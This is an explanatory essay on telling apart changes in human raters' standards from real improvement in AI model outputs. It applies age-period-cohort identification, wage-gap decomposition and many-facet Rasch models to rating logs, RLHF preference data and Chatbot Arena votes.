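# Telling changes in raters' taste from changes in the outputs they rate

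## Why a change in ratings has two possible causes

Companies that build AI models pay people to judge what the models write, and public websites gather similar judgments from volunteers. Developers treat these ratings as a measure of quality. If the average is higher than last year's, the models may have improved, or the raters' standards may have changed. Standards can change over months or years as expectations rise, tastes change, and new raters replace those who leave. Examiners, pathologists and demographers have met the same measurement problem.

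Suppose a group of raters gives a model's outputs an average of 6.0 out of 10 in January. An output is whatever the raters judge, such as an answer, a summary, a voice sample or an idea. By December the developer has a new model, and the raters working then give its outputs an average of 6.6. Two sets of outputs and two rating dates make four combinations, and the developer has averages for only two of them.

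| | January raters | December raters |
|---|---|---|
| Old outputs | 6.0 | not observed |
| New outputs | not observed | 6.6 |

The new outputs may be better by 0.6, with the raters judging as they did in January. Or the new outputs may be better by 1.2 and the raters stricter by 0.6, which hides half of the improvement. It is also possible that the model has not improved at all and the raters have become 0.6 more generous. All three explanations fit the table exactly. Even ten million more ratings in each of the two filled cells would only make the averages more precise and would not show which explanation is right. The developer could have stored the old outputs and asked the December raters to score them, in which case an average of 6.0 would favour the first explanation and 5.4 the second. Nobody could have filled the remaining cell, because the new outputs did not exist in January.

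### How developers collect and use ratings

*Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) lists several uses of human judgments in developing a model, including fine-tuning, preference data for reinforcement learning, training automated judges, and labelling the quality of finished outputs. The raters often come from crowdsourcing networks such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, or from annotation companies that hire specialists for temporary projects. Testing organisations that score essays tend to have larger pools of better-trained raters, many of whom stay for years.

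Raters may score one output at a time on a scale. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish re-analysed an OpenAI summarisation study in which 15 trained raters scored summaries of news articles from 1 to 7 for coverage, factual accuracy, coherence and overall quality. The summaries came from 19 sources. Most were models, and the rest included human-written summaries for comparison.

The other common format is the pairwise preference, in which a rater sees two outputs for the same prompt and records which is better. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, a visitor writes a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models, and votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad" (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026, *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*). The site reveals the models' names only after the vote and builds a public leaderboard from the results.

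Pairwise preferences are also the raw material of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method of training a model to produce what people prefer. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, set out the steps. Developers first fine-tune a model on chosen examples. They then train a second model, the reward model, to give each response *y* to a prompt *x* a score *r*(*x*, *y*) that predicts the raters' choices. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model:

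P(*y* preferred to *y*′) = σ( *r*(*x*, *y*) − *r*(*x*, *y*′) )

Here σ converts any number into a probability, and a difference of zero gives one half. Finally, the developers tune the language model to score highly on the reward model while staying close to its earlier behaviour.

Fitting this formula to labels from many people and dates assumes that the labels all reflect a single stable preference. If raters' errors are independent and centered on that preference, they average out as more labels are added. But Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that averaging doesn't remove a shift in one direction that many raters share. Their concern is strain on annotators who work under distressing conditions, which they offer as a hypothesis, without data. The statistical point applies to any shared shift, including a slow change in what people expect of a machine.

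Attributing a change in ratings to the wrong cause therefore creates problems in both training and evaluation. A developer who pools training labels from different years teaches the reward model a mixture of standards and may mistake it for a single standard. A provider who sees ratings fall may withdraw a release that was as good as its predecessor, and a buyer who sees them rise may pay for progress that did not happen. Chen and colleagues add that removing the raters' part of a change is not always right. If people now need more from a model, a team that trains for today's users should adopt the new standard, but a team that measures progress since 2023 needs the 2023 standard. Both teams have to know how much of the change came from the raters.

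### The kinds of change

A *shift in standards* is any change over time in the rating that the pool of raters gives an unchanged output. It can happen in two ways, which call for different remedies.

*Rater drift* is change within individual raters who continue rating. For example, a rater who gave a summary 7 in January gives the same summary 6 in December, after a year of reading better ones. The word "drift" comes from measurement theory, where it has a somewhat wider meaning. *Detecting differential rater functioning over time (DRIFT)* (2001) applies it to a class of effects in which raters and time interact, including practice, fatigue, and using the extremes of the scale more or less often.

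*Rater turnover* is the part of a change in ratings that comes from different people doing the rating. If a generous rater leaves and a severe one arrives, the average falls even though nobody has changed their mind. Raters can differ in severity even within a small, trained group. In the summarisation data, Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish found three of the 15 raters consistently lenient and three others mostly severe. Training and background matter too. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) reports that college-educated general readers preferred the writing quality of AI-generated excerpts to that of excerpts by expert human writers when the models worked from prompts alone (the odds ratio was 1.82, where 1 would mean no preference). Text that a detector flagged more strongly as machine-made did worse mainly among readers with a master's degree in creative writing.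 A company that replaced general readers with trained writers could expect lower marks for such text as soon as it made the change.

Drift and turnover describe who is responsible for a shift, but shifts also differ in form. A *leniency shift* raises or lowers all ratings equally, so their order stays the same. For example, outputs that would have earned 7 and 5 now earn 6.5 and 4.5. A *taste shift* changes the weight that raters give to features such as length, tone or formatting, so some outputs' ratings rise relative to others. A long answer might score 7 in January and a short one 6. If raters tire of length, the long answer may score 6 in December and the short one 7, which reverses the ranking without changing the average.

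Raters can change how much weight they give to many features of a response. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) cites earlier findings that people overestimate how factual assertive responses are and prefer responses that agree with them, and that models trained to imitate human judgments favour longer answers.

Leniency shifts and taste shifts affect pairwise data differently. The Bradley–Terry formula depends only on the difference between two scores, which stays the same if both drop by half a point, so a pure leniency shift doesn't change forced choices. A taste shift can change that difference, and therefore the choices. A developer who replaces rating scales with preferences is therefore protected against raters who have become uniformly stricter, but not against raters who have changed their idea of a good answer.

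Voters on Chatbot Arena probably became harder to satisfy, with little sign that their preferences between models changed. Chen and colleagues studied 1,260,967 votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024, on pairs of models whose versions did not change. Within the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, against a mean of 17.1%. Among votes in 2024 that picked a winner, the stronger model won as often at the end as at the start. Chen and colleagues assume that a voter rejects both answers when the better one falls below some threshold of acceptability. They attribute the rise to voters either raising that threshold or looking more closely and noticing more flaws. However, the outputs still varied, because each visitor wrote a new prompt. The stronger model's flat overall share could also hide changes of taste that helped some models and hurt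 others by about the same amount.

*Random inconsistency* differs from a shift in standards because it has no direction. People who judge the same thing twice often disagree with themselves. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a rhetorical habit in research papers, two annotators each labelled 80 hidden repeats. The first kept the same label on 61 of them and the second on 67. The first annotator changed three labels to "annoying" and four from "annoying" to something else, which is what chance would produce. There is also a hint of a real shift in the second annotator's labels. Among recent papers, the rate of "annoying" labels rose from 5.6% in one batch to 10.0% in a second batch, labelled on a different day, and was flat within each. We can't tell from the rate alone whether the annotator or the batch of items was responsible.

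### Why raters may be changing now

The people who rate model outputs also read them at work, in search results and in messages from colleagues, and their use of language models has grown quickly. Steady exposure could plausibly change what they find clear, polished or trite. Research gives some indirect support for this, since human writing over the same years moved towards the style of language models and, in some places, partly back.

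In *Writing in Symbiosis*, Doshi and Li (2025) tracked computer science preprints and public messages on Discord, a chat platform, all in English, from January 2021 to December 2024. They measured how poorly two language models predicted each document, per character. One was GPT-2 Medium, a small model they trained only on text from before 2022, and the other was Llama-3-8B, a modern model. They then subtracted Llama's figure from GPT-2's, so a large gap marks writing that the modern model predicts much better than the model trained on older text. By mid-2023 the mean gap had risen by 23% in the Discord messages and 15% in the preprints. It then fell through late 2023 and 2024, to 18% and 12% below the peak, respectively. If these declines are percentages of the peak, they cancel nearly all of the rise (1.23 × 0.82 is about 1.01).

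The averages combine quite different individuals. Doshi and Li compared the earlier and later writing of 2,100 Discord users and grouped them with a clustering algorithm. In one group of 370, people's writing had become more like model text. In another of 442, it had stayed distinct from model text or become more so. Another 866 users changed their style moderately while writing more about AI, and about a fifth of the users fitted no group.

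*AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (Juzek, 2026) covers more languages and measures something simpler, the frequency of single words. Juzek took up to 100,000 news sentences per language from 2020 and 2021, gave the first half of each to the model GPT-4.1-mini, and compared its continuation with the human-written second half. In English, "emphasize" appeared in 5,180 of the model's continuations and 16 of the human ones. Juzek then counted the 20 content words that the model overused most in each language in real news text. Their frequency rose by 15.1% on average between 2020–2021 and 2023–2024, while the frequency of words that people and the model use about equally often fell by 4.5%. The overused words became more common in 26 languages, with the largest rise in Romanian (88.9%), and less common in eight, including Persian, where they fell by 33.2%.

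These results are correlational, and the mix of news sources in the collection varies from year to year in ways that Juzek could not control for. The average rise shrinks to 9.9% when the analysis covers the 50 most overused words instead of 20. The news data end in 2024, too early to show any later decline.

Studies of academic prose cover later years, and they find that some words did decline. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues, 2026) examined 14,262 papers from a large conference on human–computer interaction and found that words typical of AI text peaked around 2024 and then became less common. *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?* (2026) reports that "delve" rose in 2024 and declined in 2025, while "underscore" kept rising. According to *LLM Detection as an Intervention* (2026), far more style words rose and then fell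 in preprints between 2022 and 2025 than in any of the earlier periods it compares.

Doshi and Li attribute the decline in their data to writers avoiding model-like prose after it acquired a stigma. The decline could also have happened without writers changing their minds. If newer models use the old marker words less often, text drafted with their help would contain fewer of them. The earlier rise is also ambiguous, because a newspaper that prints more machine-drafted sentences will contain more of the machine's vocabulary, whatever its journalists and readers think of it.

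Doshi and Li's study and Juzek's both measured how people write, and neither asked anyone to rate anything. Someone may let a model draft an email and still find the result bland, or cut "delve" from a manuscript for fear of a reviewer while having no objection to the word. The writing evidence also doesn't show which way raters' taste would drift. Juzek suggests that repeated exposure makes a model's preferred words familiar, easier to process and so more acceptable, and raters affected in that way would score model style higher. Raters tired of the same phrases would score it lower. The groups that Doshi and Li found among Discord authors make it conceivable that both happen at once in different people. A pool's average rating could then hold steady while its members' tastes diverged.

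## The algebra of the problem: age, period and cohort

Demographers face the same problem when they explain changes in a population. People change as they age (an age effect), events in a given year affect people of all ages (a period effect), and people born at different times differ from one another (a cohort effect). Fosse and Winship (2019), in *Analyzing Age-Period-Cohort Data*, use vocabulary as an example. People pick up words when young and may lose some in old age, radio and television have reduced reading at all ages, and later cohorts have stayed in education longer.

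Suppose a survey in 2020 finds that sixty-year-olds know fewer words than forty-year-olds. It can't show whether age or birth year is responsible, because everyone aged sixty in 2020 was born around 1960. Interviewing the same people again in 2040 can't separate the effect of age from that of the survey year, because both will have increased by twenty years. Age always equals the survey year minus the birth year, so nobody can change one of the three while holding the other two fixed.

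Statisticians call a quantity *identified* if unlimited data of the kind at hand would determine its value exactly. Fosse and Winship (2019) explain in *Bounding Analyses of Age-Period-Cohort Effects* that the separate straight-line trends in age, period and cohort are not identified at any sample size. *Thinking Clearly About Age, Period, and Cohort Effects* makes the same point about studies that follow several cohorts for years.

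### Outputs: vintage, rating date and age

An output has a *vintage* (the date when a model produced it), a *rating date* and an *age*, which is the time between the two. Therefore

rating date = vintage + age

Suppose that each of the three has a steady influence and that the influences add up. With time in years, the expected rating is

expected rating = *c* + *a*·age + *p*·date + *v*·vintage

Here *c* is a starting level. The slope *a* is what an output gains or loses with each year of age, *p* is the yearly shift in the raters' standards, and *v* is the improvement from one year's outputs to the next. *a*, *p* and *v* are all in points per year.

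Many outputs are rated only once, when they are new. Their age is then zero and their vintage equals the rating date, so the formula reduces to *c* + (*p* + *v*)·date. These ratings identify only the sum *p* + *v*. For the developer whose average rose from 6.0 to 6.6, the sum is 0.6 (treating January to December as a full year), and any split of that 0.6 between raters and outputs fits the data.

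Storing old outputs and asking later raters to score them adds information. Replacing the date with vintage + age gives

expected rating = *c* + (*a* + *p*)·age + (*p* + *v*)·vintage

These ratings identify *a* + *p* and *p* + *v*, and subtracting the first from the second gives *v* − *a*. Suppose the old outputs, which scored 6.0 in January, score 5.4 in December. Then *a* + *p* = −0.6, *p* + *v* = 0.6 and *v* − *a* = 1.2. The third equation follows from the first two, so there are only two independent equations for three unknown slopes. Each row below fits equally well.

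| Assumption | *a* | *p* | *v* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs do not lose value with age | 0 | −0.6 | 1.2 |
| Outputs lose 0.4 a year with age | −0.4 | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| Raters' standards are constant | −0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| New outputs are no better than old ones | −1.2 | 0.6 | 0 |

With slopes (0, −0.6, 1.2), the old outputs lose 0.6 by December because the raters have become stricter. With (−0.4, −0.2, 0.8), they lose 0.4 from age and 0.2 from stricter raters. Both sets of slopes predict 5.4 for the old outputs and 6.6 for the new ones, and they also agree exactly for every other vintage and date. *Systematic simulation of age-period-cohort analysis* (Matsumoto, 2023) gives the general rule. In this notation, adding any number to *a* and *v* and subtracting the same number from *p* leaves every prediction unchanged. In a graph with one axis for each slope, the possible answers form a straight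 line, which methodologists call the solution line.

How much of the decline we assign to age depends on what we count as an age effect. An answer that names the holder of an office may be correct when a model writes it and false a year later. An answer about this week's news may be of little use to someone reading it next year. Raters who care about accuracy and usefulness as much as before will mark both answers down, because the world has changed and the answers now meet the same criteria less well.

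Dislike of a dated style counts as a taste shift, because the raters' idea of a good answer has changed. For example, a cheerful opening line that pleased raters in 2024 may irritate them in 2026, although the text answers the prompt as well as it ever did. The ratings alone can't distinguish this from an effect of age. If each year that an output's style lags behind the fashion lowers its rating by 0.4 points, the data look the same as with an age slope of −0.4. They also look the same as with a date slope of −0.4 and a vintage slope of +0.4, meaning that raters demand a more current style each year and newer outputs supply it. A developer who wants to attribute the drop to age therefore needs evidence from outside the ratings, such as a count of stored answers that have become false. Choosing prompts whose answers don't expire, such as requests to summarise a supplied article, makes it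 easier to defend setting *a* to zero.

### Bends and breaks

Only the straight-line trends are unidentified. Gascoigne and Smith (2021), in *Using smoothing splines to resolve the curvature identifiability problem in age-period-cohort models*, express this in terms of derivatives. The first derivatives of the three effects (their slopes) are not identified, but the second derivatives (the rates at which the slopes change) are. Moving along the solution line changes each effect's slope by the same amount at every point, which leaves its curvature unchanged.

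Suppose the ratings of stored outputs of every vintage fell by 0.2 points a year until July and by 0.8 a year afterwards. Nobody can tell from the ratings how much of either figure comes from the outputs' age. But the decline steepened by 0.6 points a year in July for outputs of all ages, so that change comes from the rating date.

Sudden breaks work in the same way. If a company issues stricter guidelines on 1 July and the ratings of all stored outputs fall by 0.5 overnight, age can't explain the fall, since each output is only a day older. If the company instead releases a new model on 1 July, the break is between outputs made before and after that day, no matter when raters score them. A developer who knows the dates can therefore measure the immediate effect of a guideline or a release. This helps correct a series of ratings across the break, but it doesn't help measure taste that changes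 slowly between breaks.

This reasoning requires stored outputs. When raters see only new ones, vintage and rating date coincide, so even the bends are ambiguous. A fall on 1 July could come from the guideline or from the model. The developer can tell which only if it knows that just one thing changed that day, so it can't tell if it updated its model and its guidelines together.

Errors also arise when the age groups and the time periods have different widths, as in British mortality data grouped by week and by five-year age group. Gascoigne and Smith show that bends are then no longer identified, and standard models produce a cyclical pattern that has nothing to do with mortality. A developer who groups outputs by quarter but has them rated again once a year could find similar cycles in the ratings. To fix this, Gascoigne and Smith fit smooth curves with a penalty on sharp bends, which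 removed the false cycles in their simulations.

### Raters: entry cohort and tenure

The same identity holds for the people who do the rating. A rater's *entry cohort* is the date when the rater started, and *tenure* is the time since then, so

rating date = entry cohort + tenure

Raters may become stricter with experience (a tenure effect), expectations may rise among all raters at once (a date effect), and the people a company hires this year may be more generous than those it hired last year (an entry-cohort effect). Let the slopes be *t* for tenure, *q* for date and *e* for entry cohort, and suppose the raters score stored outputs that don't lose value with age.

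Following the same raters over time identifies *t* + *q*, because their tenure and the calendar advance together. Comparing experienced and new raters on a single day identifies *t* − *e*, because they differ in both tenure and entry date. Panel studies and one-off surveys each give only one such combination, and Fosse and Winship warn that researchers often wrongly believe these designs are immune to the problem.

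Suppose each returning rater's marks fall by 0.8 a year, and that on any given day a rater with one more year of tenure scores 0.2 lower. Experience may make raters stricter by 0.2 a year while rising expectations lower marks by another 0.6 a year and all entry cohorts start out alike, which gives (*t*, *q*, *e*) = (−0.2, −0.6, 0). Or experience may have no effect, while rising expectations lower marks by 0.8 a year and each year's recruits are more generous by 0.2 than the previous year's, which gives (0, −0.8, 0.2).

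The ratings are enough to separate how much of the shift is rater drift and how much is turnover. Drift is *t* + *q*, or −0.8 a year. If the mix of experienced and new raters stays the same, the pool's average falls by only 0.6 a year, because *q* + *e* = −0.6. The difference of +0.2 comes from turnover, as newcomers replace stricter veterans. The cause of the drift remains unknown. To reverse it, a company would retrain experienced raters if tenure were responsible, but retraining would be the wrong remedy if everyone's expectations had risen. Separating tenure from date requires both a design in which new and returning raters score the same outputs and an assumption about how recruits differ.

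(Epidemiologists use "drift" in another sense. In *Burden of cancer attributable to occupational asbestos exposure in the Americas, 1990–2023*, for instance, it means the combined straight-line effect of period and birth cohort, which corresponds to *p* + *v* for outputs.)

A complete rating log records both the outputs and the raters. Output age, vintage, tenure, entry cohort and date each have a slope, but two identities link these variables, so the log identifies only three independent combinations of the slopes. If a returning rater scores an old answer lower than before, a fact in it may have gone stale (output age), expectations may have risen (date), or the rater may have become more experienced (tenure). The log identifies only the sum of those three slopes.

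### Proposed ways out

Any method that produces a single value for each slope must add an assumption that the data do not contain. The most common way to do this is to leave out one of the three variables. A developer who attributes the whole rise in ratings to progress has left out the rating date, in effect setting *p* to zero. Fosse and Winship point out that leaving out a variable removes its bends as well as its slope, and that one can at least use the data to test whether the bends are absent.

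In the 1970s and 1980s researchers preferred *equality constraints*, which assume that two neighbouring groups have the same effect. One analysis of tuberculosis, for example, assumed the same effect for children aged five to nine and ten to fourteen. A single assumption like this fixes an entire trend. Suppose standards tighten steadily by 0.6 points a year, or 0.05 a month, and an analyst assumes that they did not change between January and February. The assumption is wrong by only 0.05 points, too little for anyone to notice, but it makes the estimated trend in standards flat for the whole year and moves the missing 0.6 points into the slopes for age and vintage. Fosse and Winship cite Rodgers's 1982 warning that a tiny mismatch between such a constraint and reality can have very large effects on the estimates. Comparing how well models fit doesn't show which constraint is right, because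 models with different constraints of this kind fit identically.

The *intrinsic estimator*, which became popular in the 2000s, replaces the analyst's choice with a mathematical rule. Among all the solutions that fit the data equally well, it picks the one with the smallest sum of squared effects. Its defenders stress that its estimates are unbiased and vary little between samples. Fosse and Winship reply that "unbiased" here means only that the estimates from repeated samples average out to what the estimator would give for the whole population, which may not be the true effects.

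The running example shows how arbitrary the result can be. One version of the rule, which Matsumoto uses as a close equivalent of the intrinsic estimator, minimises the sum of the squared effects of every age, date and vintage. With outputs of three ages rated on three dates, it gives *p* = +0.34. With ten ages and ten dates it gives +0.40, even though the underlying slopes are the same. In both cases the raters seem to have grown more generous, but the ratings fit just as well if they became stricter by 0.6 a year. The estimate depends on the size of the table because three ages and three dates involve five vintages, while ten of each involve nineteen. The vintage effects therefore dominate the sum of squares, and the rule pushes their slope towards zero, to 0.26 and 0.20 respectively.

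*Random-effects models* contain a less visible assumption. They treat effects, such as those of birth cohorts, as draws from a bell curve centred on zero. Ordinary software then produces estimates without warning, which led some researchers to think the problem was solved. Luo and Hodges (2019), in *Constraints in Random Effects Age-Period-Cohort Models*, prove that when one of the three effects is random, the model forces that effect's straight-line trend to be zero. When two are random, the assumption is even harder to see because it depends on how much those effects depart from a straight line.

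Luo and Hodges show the consequences using survey answers about happiness from 54,674 Americans between 1974 and 2014. In their models with random cohort effects, happiness fell in the most recent decade and differed little between cohorts. With fixed cohort effects, happiness did not change over the forty years, and younger cohorts were less happy than older ones. An analyst of ratings who models entry cohorts as random, and tenure and date as fixed, likewise assumes no overall trend toward stricter or more generous rating from earlier to later recruits.

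Bayesian smoothing assumes that effects change little from one group to the next. Matsumoto tested it on 13 sets of artificial data with known slopes. A random-walk model, which penalises differences between neighbouring groups, recovered the true values well in 10 of them. A random-effects model and the near-equivalent of the intrinsic estimator did so in 4 each. In the failures of all three methods, the estimated cohort slopes were too close to zero. The 10 successes are weaker evidence than they seem, because Matsumoto gave a zigzag to every effect that had a slope and to no other. The zigzags could be identified, so they were a clue to which effects had slopes. If raters' standards change smoothly, the data contain no such clue.

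Other priors restrict only the changes in slope and leave the slopes themselves undetermined. Jiménez González, Mattei and colleagues (2026), in *Methodological insights in Bayesian Age-Period-Cohort analysis*, use such a prior to study the decline of fertility in Puerto Rico. They still have to set the first period's effect to zero and hold the effects of two adjacent birth cohorts close to zero, which is a softer form of equality constraint.

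Fosse and Winship propose calculating bounds instead of single values. The analyst states a plausible range for one slope and uses the identified sums to derive ranges for the others. Suppose a check of the stored answers finds that about one in ten has become false after a year, and that a false statement lowers an answer's rating by at most two points. Then *a* lies between −0.2 and 0. Since *a* + *p* = −0.6, *p* must lie between −0.6 and −0.4, and since *v* − *a* = 1.2, *v* must lie between 1.0 and 1.2. Whichever values in these ranges are right, the raters have become stricter and the outputs have improved by more than the raw ratings suggest.

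Sometimes knowing the sign of one slope is enough to put limits on the others. If outputs never gain value with age, so that *a* is at most zero, then raters can't have become stricter by more than 0.6 a year. If raters have not become more generous either, *v* lies between 0.6 and 1.2. The data can also rule out a combination of assumptions. Since *a* + *p* = −0.6, outputs can't have held their value if raters are as generous as before.

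Bends can narrow the range further. Suppose the identified part of the age effect rises by 0.3 during an output's first year. If the total age effect never rises, the slope *a* must be −0.3 or lower to cancel that increase, and *p* must then be −0.3 or higher.

Researchers now use bounds alongside older methods. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Digital exclusion among middle-aged and older adults in China*, used bounds to check a random-effects analysis, assuming, for example, that people are more likely to be offline at older ages. *In-person social isolation in the age of smartphones* describes the approach as the state of the art. Bounds are only as good as the range they assume, but critics can see and dispute that range, which they cannot do with a constraint hidden in software.

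### Whether separate effects exist

Some critics think it is a mistake to look for three separate effects. Luo and Hodges (2019), in *The Age-Period-Cohort-Interaction Model for Describing and Investigating Inter-Cohort Deviations*, argue that the usual reading of a regression slope makes no sense here, because a cohort can't vary while age and period stay fixed. They follow the demographer Norman Ryder, who held that cohorts come to differ when a social change affects people of different ages differently. On this view, a cohort effect is an interaction between age and period. Luo and Hodges therefore first estimate what age and period predict by themselves, then look for cohorts that depart from the prediction.

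The criticism also affects the bends, because the square of a vintage, written in terms of date and age, contains the product of the two. If raters on later dates are especially hard on old outputs, this may appear in an additive model as a bend in the quality of successive vintages. So the bends are identified only if the effects are additive.

Fosse and Winship answer the point about meaning by treating age, period and cohort as stand-ins for underlying causes. A period effect on political alienation, for example, is shorthand for the effects of unemployment or of who is president. In ratings, vintage stands for the models' abilities, date for what raters expect, and age for facts that have gone out of date. The answer suits ratings well because each of these could change without the others.

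Luo and Hodges' alternative is also a poor fit for measuring progress, because its definition of a vintage effect excludes steady improvement, which is what a developer wants to know about. In the running example, adding 0.6 points for each year of the date and subtracting 1.2 for each year of age reproduces every rating exactly. No vintage departs from that prediction, so their model would show no vintage effect, even if each year's outputs were 1.2 points better than the last.

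Their objection to additivity is harder to dismiss. A leniency shift is uniform and fits an additive model, but a taste shift generally doesn't.

### Two exact answers from one table

To see the difficulty in the table of old and new outputs, suppose that age has no effect, that December raters gave the old outputs 5.4, and that January raters would have given the new outputs 6.9.

| | January standards | December standards |
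|---|---|---|
| Old outputs | 6.0 | 5.4 |
| New outputs | 6.9 (hypothetical) | 6.6 |

The average rose by 0.6, from 6.0 to 6.6. Changing the standards first, while keeping the old outputs, lowers the average from 6.0 to 5.4, and then changing the outputs raises it to 6.6. In this order, the raters contribute −0.6 and the outputs +1.2. Changing the outputs first raises the average from 6.0 to 6.9, and then changing the standards lowers it to 6.6, so the raters contribute −0.3 and the outputs +0.9. Both calculations are exact, but they differ because the change in standards lowered the scores of the old outputs more than those of the new ones. An additive model would have put 7.2 in the hypothetical cell instead of 6.9, and both orders would have given the same split.

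Economists use the same arithmetic to explain gaps in average wages between groups, under the name of the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition. Suppose that raters care about how many sources an answer cites, and that old outputs cite one source on average and new outputs two. January raters start from 5.1 and add 0.9 per source. December raters start from 4.2 and add 1.2 per source. These figures reproduce all four cells. The basic formula given by Jann (2024), in *Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition*, has two terms:

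change = (change in features) × (December weights) + (January features) × (change in weights)

"Weights" here include the starting level. One extra source at the December weight contributes +1.2. For an output with one source, the change in weights contributes −0.6, because the starting level fell by 0.9 and the weight on each source rose by 0.3. If we instead use the January weight for the extra source and December features for the change in weights, the contributions are +0.9 and −0.3. Jann notes that variants of the method differ in exactly this choice.

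Jann also sets out a three-term version that avoids choosing an order. It measures the change in outputs at January weights (+0.9) and the change in weights on the old outputs (−0.6), and reports the remainder as an interaction (+0.3). The interaction is the one extra source multiplied by the 0.3-point rise in the value raters give a source. Biewen (2012), in *Additive Decompositions with Interaction Effects*, favours explicit interaction terms, arguing that methods that change one factor after another treat interactions too restrictively.

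Demographers have an older method with the same aim, developed by Evelyn Kitagawa. It divides the difference between two populations' overall rates into a part due to differences in their composition and a part due to differences in the rates within groups. Some recent work gives the two methods a joint name, but Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, find that they coincide only in special circumstances. In an earlier working paper, they call the joint name potentially misleading.

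To convert the old outputs' January scores to December standards, the developer needs the −0.6, which comes from actual ratings. Estimating how the new outputs would have scored by January standards requires the 6.9, which has to come from a model of the January raters. January ratings of answers with different numbers of sources would supply the 5.1 and the 0.9, provided that some of those answers cited two sources. The estimate also assumes that sources account for everything the raters would have noticed. If the new outputs are also clearer, in a way that nobody measured but January raters would have rewarded, 6.9 is too low.

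## What ordinary rating logs can show

Few developers ask new raters to score old outputs. Most have only a log of ratings from their normal work, in which each output was rated once or a few times, soon after a model produced it. They can use such a log to compare raters who worked at the same time. To find a change that all raters share, they also need data such as ratings of the same outputs on several dates or a second measure of quality.

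### What the logs leave out

According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, researchers can usually see the responses and the choice between them in the preference data behind RLHF. Timestamps are often available, but rater identifiers are unreliable. The raters' history is usually missing, including what they had read before, how long they had been working and when they took breaks.

Chatbot Arena records little about its voters. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (Zhao, Rush and Goyal, 2024) reports that the site tells visitors apart by IP address, so one person voting from home and from work counts as two. An analyst with such a log can see that votes changed, but can't reliably tell how much of the change came from raters changing their taste and how much from different people voting.

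Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesize that strained annotators prefer responses that offer immediate emotional validation. They have no data to test this yet, so they propose an audit that uses proxies for the missing history. The share of distressing prompts among a rater's recent tasks would stand in for exposure, and timestamps would give the length of each session. Analysts would also look for dates when labels changed abruptly and compare them with known events, such as a new rubric or model version. The hypothesis would lose support if labels stayed stable after controlling for prompt topic, model version and rubric.

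The same approach could test whether reading thousands of model outputs changes a rater's taste, with the number of outputs rated so far as the proxy. But if a company replaces its model every quarter, controlling for model version removes any drift between quarters along with the differences between models. The analyst can then see only the changes that happen while one version is in use.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also calculate how much a small shared shift could matter. Suppose 20% of labels come from raters in an altered state, who are 15 percentage points more likely to prefer a certain kind of response. The overall preference for that kind of response moves by 3 points, say from 50% to 53%, however many labels the developer collects. A reward model that fits the labels exactly gives such responses an extra 0.12 on the log-odds scale. Tuning the language model can amplify this shift.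 In the ideal case, tuning multiplies the odds of producing that kind of response by exp(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for departing from earlier behaviour. With λ = 0.1, the odds more than triple.

Shared working conditions make such a shift harder to measure. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and the correlation within each group is 0.1, their labels carry about as much information as those of 48 independent raters. These values are illustrative, and nobody has measured the correlation among RLHF raters.

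### Scores on a scale

When a log identifies its raters, an analyst can estimate how severe each one is. The usual tool in exam scoring is the many-facet Rasch model, which Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish write as

log( P(score *k*) / P(score *k* − 1) ) = θₙ − δᵢ − ρⱼ − τⱼₖ

The left side compares the chances of two neighbouring scores, such as 7 and 6. On the right, θₙ is the quality of output *n*, and δᵢ is how hard it is to score well on criterion *i*, such as coherence. ρⱼ is the severity of rater *j*, and τⱼₖ is that rater's threshold for going from a score of *k* − 1 to *k*. With separate thresholds for each rater, the model can distinguish a rater who marks everything down from one who keeps to the middle of the scale.

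Suppose a summary has quality 1.5, the criterion has difficulty 0.3 and the threshold between 6 and 7 is 0.2. For a rater of severity 0, the log-odds of a 7 over a 6 are 1.5 − 0.3 − 0.2 − 0 = 1.0, so a 7 is about 2.7 times as likely as a 6. For a rater of severity 1.0 with the same threshold, the log-odds are 0, so the two scores are equally likely.

The model estimates raters' severity from outputs that more than one rater has scored. When two raters score the same summary on the same criterion, quality and difficulty are the same for both, so a consistent difference between their scores must come from the raters. If Anna and Ben have scored some of the same summaries, and Ben and Carla some others, the model can compare Anna with Carla through Ben. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish suggest three to five raters per output, and warn that estimates become unreliable when one group of raters scores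 outputs that nobody outside the group has scored.

They applied the model to the OpenAI summarisation data, which contain 6,312 ratings of summaries of 639 news articles. Of the summaries, 371 had scores from at least two raters. Agreement between raters, measured by weighted kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), ranged from 0.31 for coherence to 0.50 for factual accuracy. These values are low partly because most raters gave very many 7s. On factual accuracy, two raters gave the same score 68.5% of the time.

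Adjusting for the raters changed the ranking. T5, which was trained on example summaries, had the highest raw average. Another model trained that way came second, and one trained with human feedback came third. After the adjustment, two models trained with human feedback ranked above all the other models and the human-written summaries. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that some models had looked strong only because lenient raters scored them.

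They call the analysis a proof of concept, and the new ranking may have causes other than raters' overall harshness. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they worked on, so a rater who is equally harsh to everything lowers all 19 scores together, which should hardly affect their order. The new ranking may owe more to uneven coverage, to the thresholds, or to fitting the model separately for each source of summaries, which gives each fit its own arbitrary zero. It may also come from raters who were harsher on some sources than on others, which the estimates do show. But those raters may simply have different taste, and removing that difference as if it were error means deciding whose taste counts.

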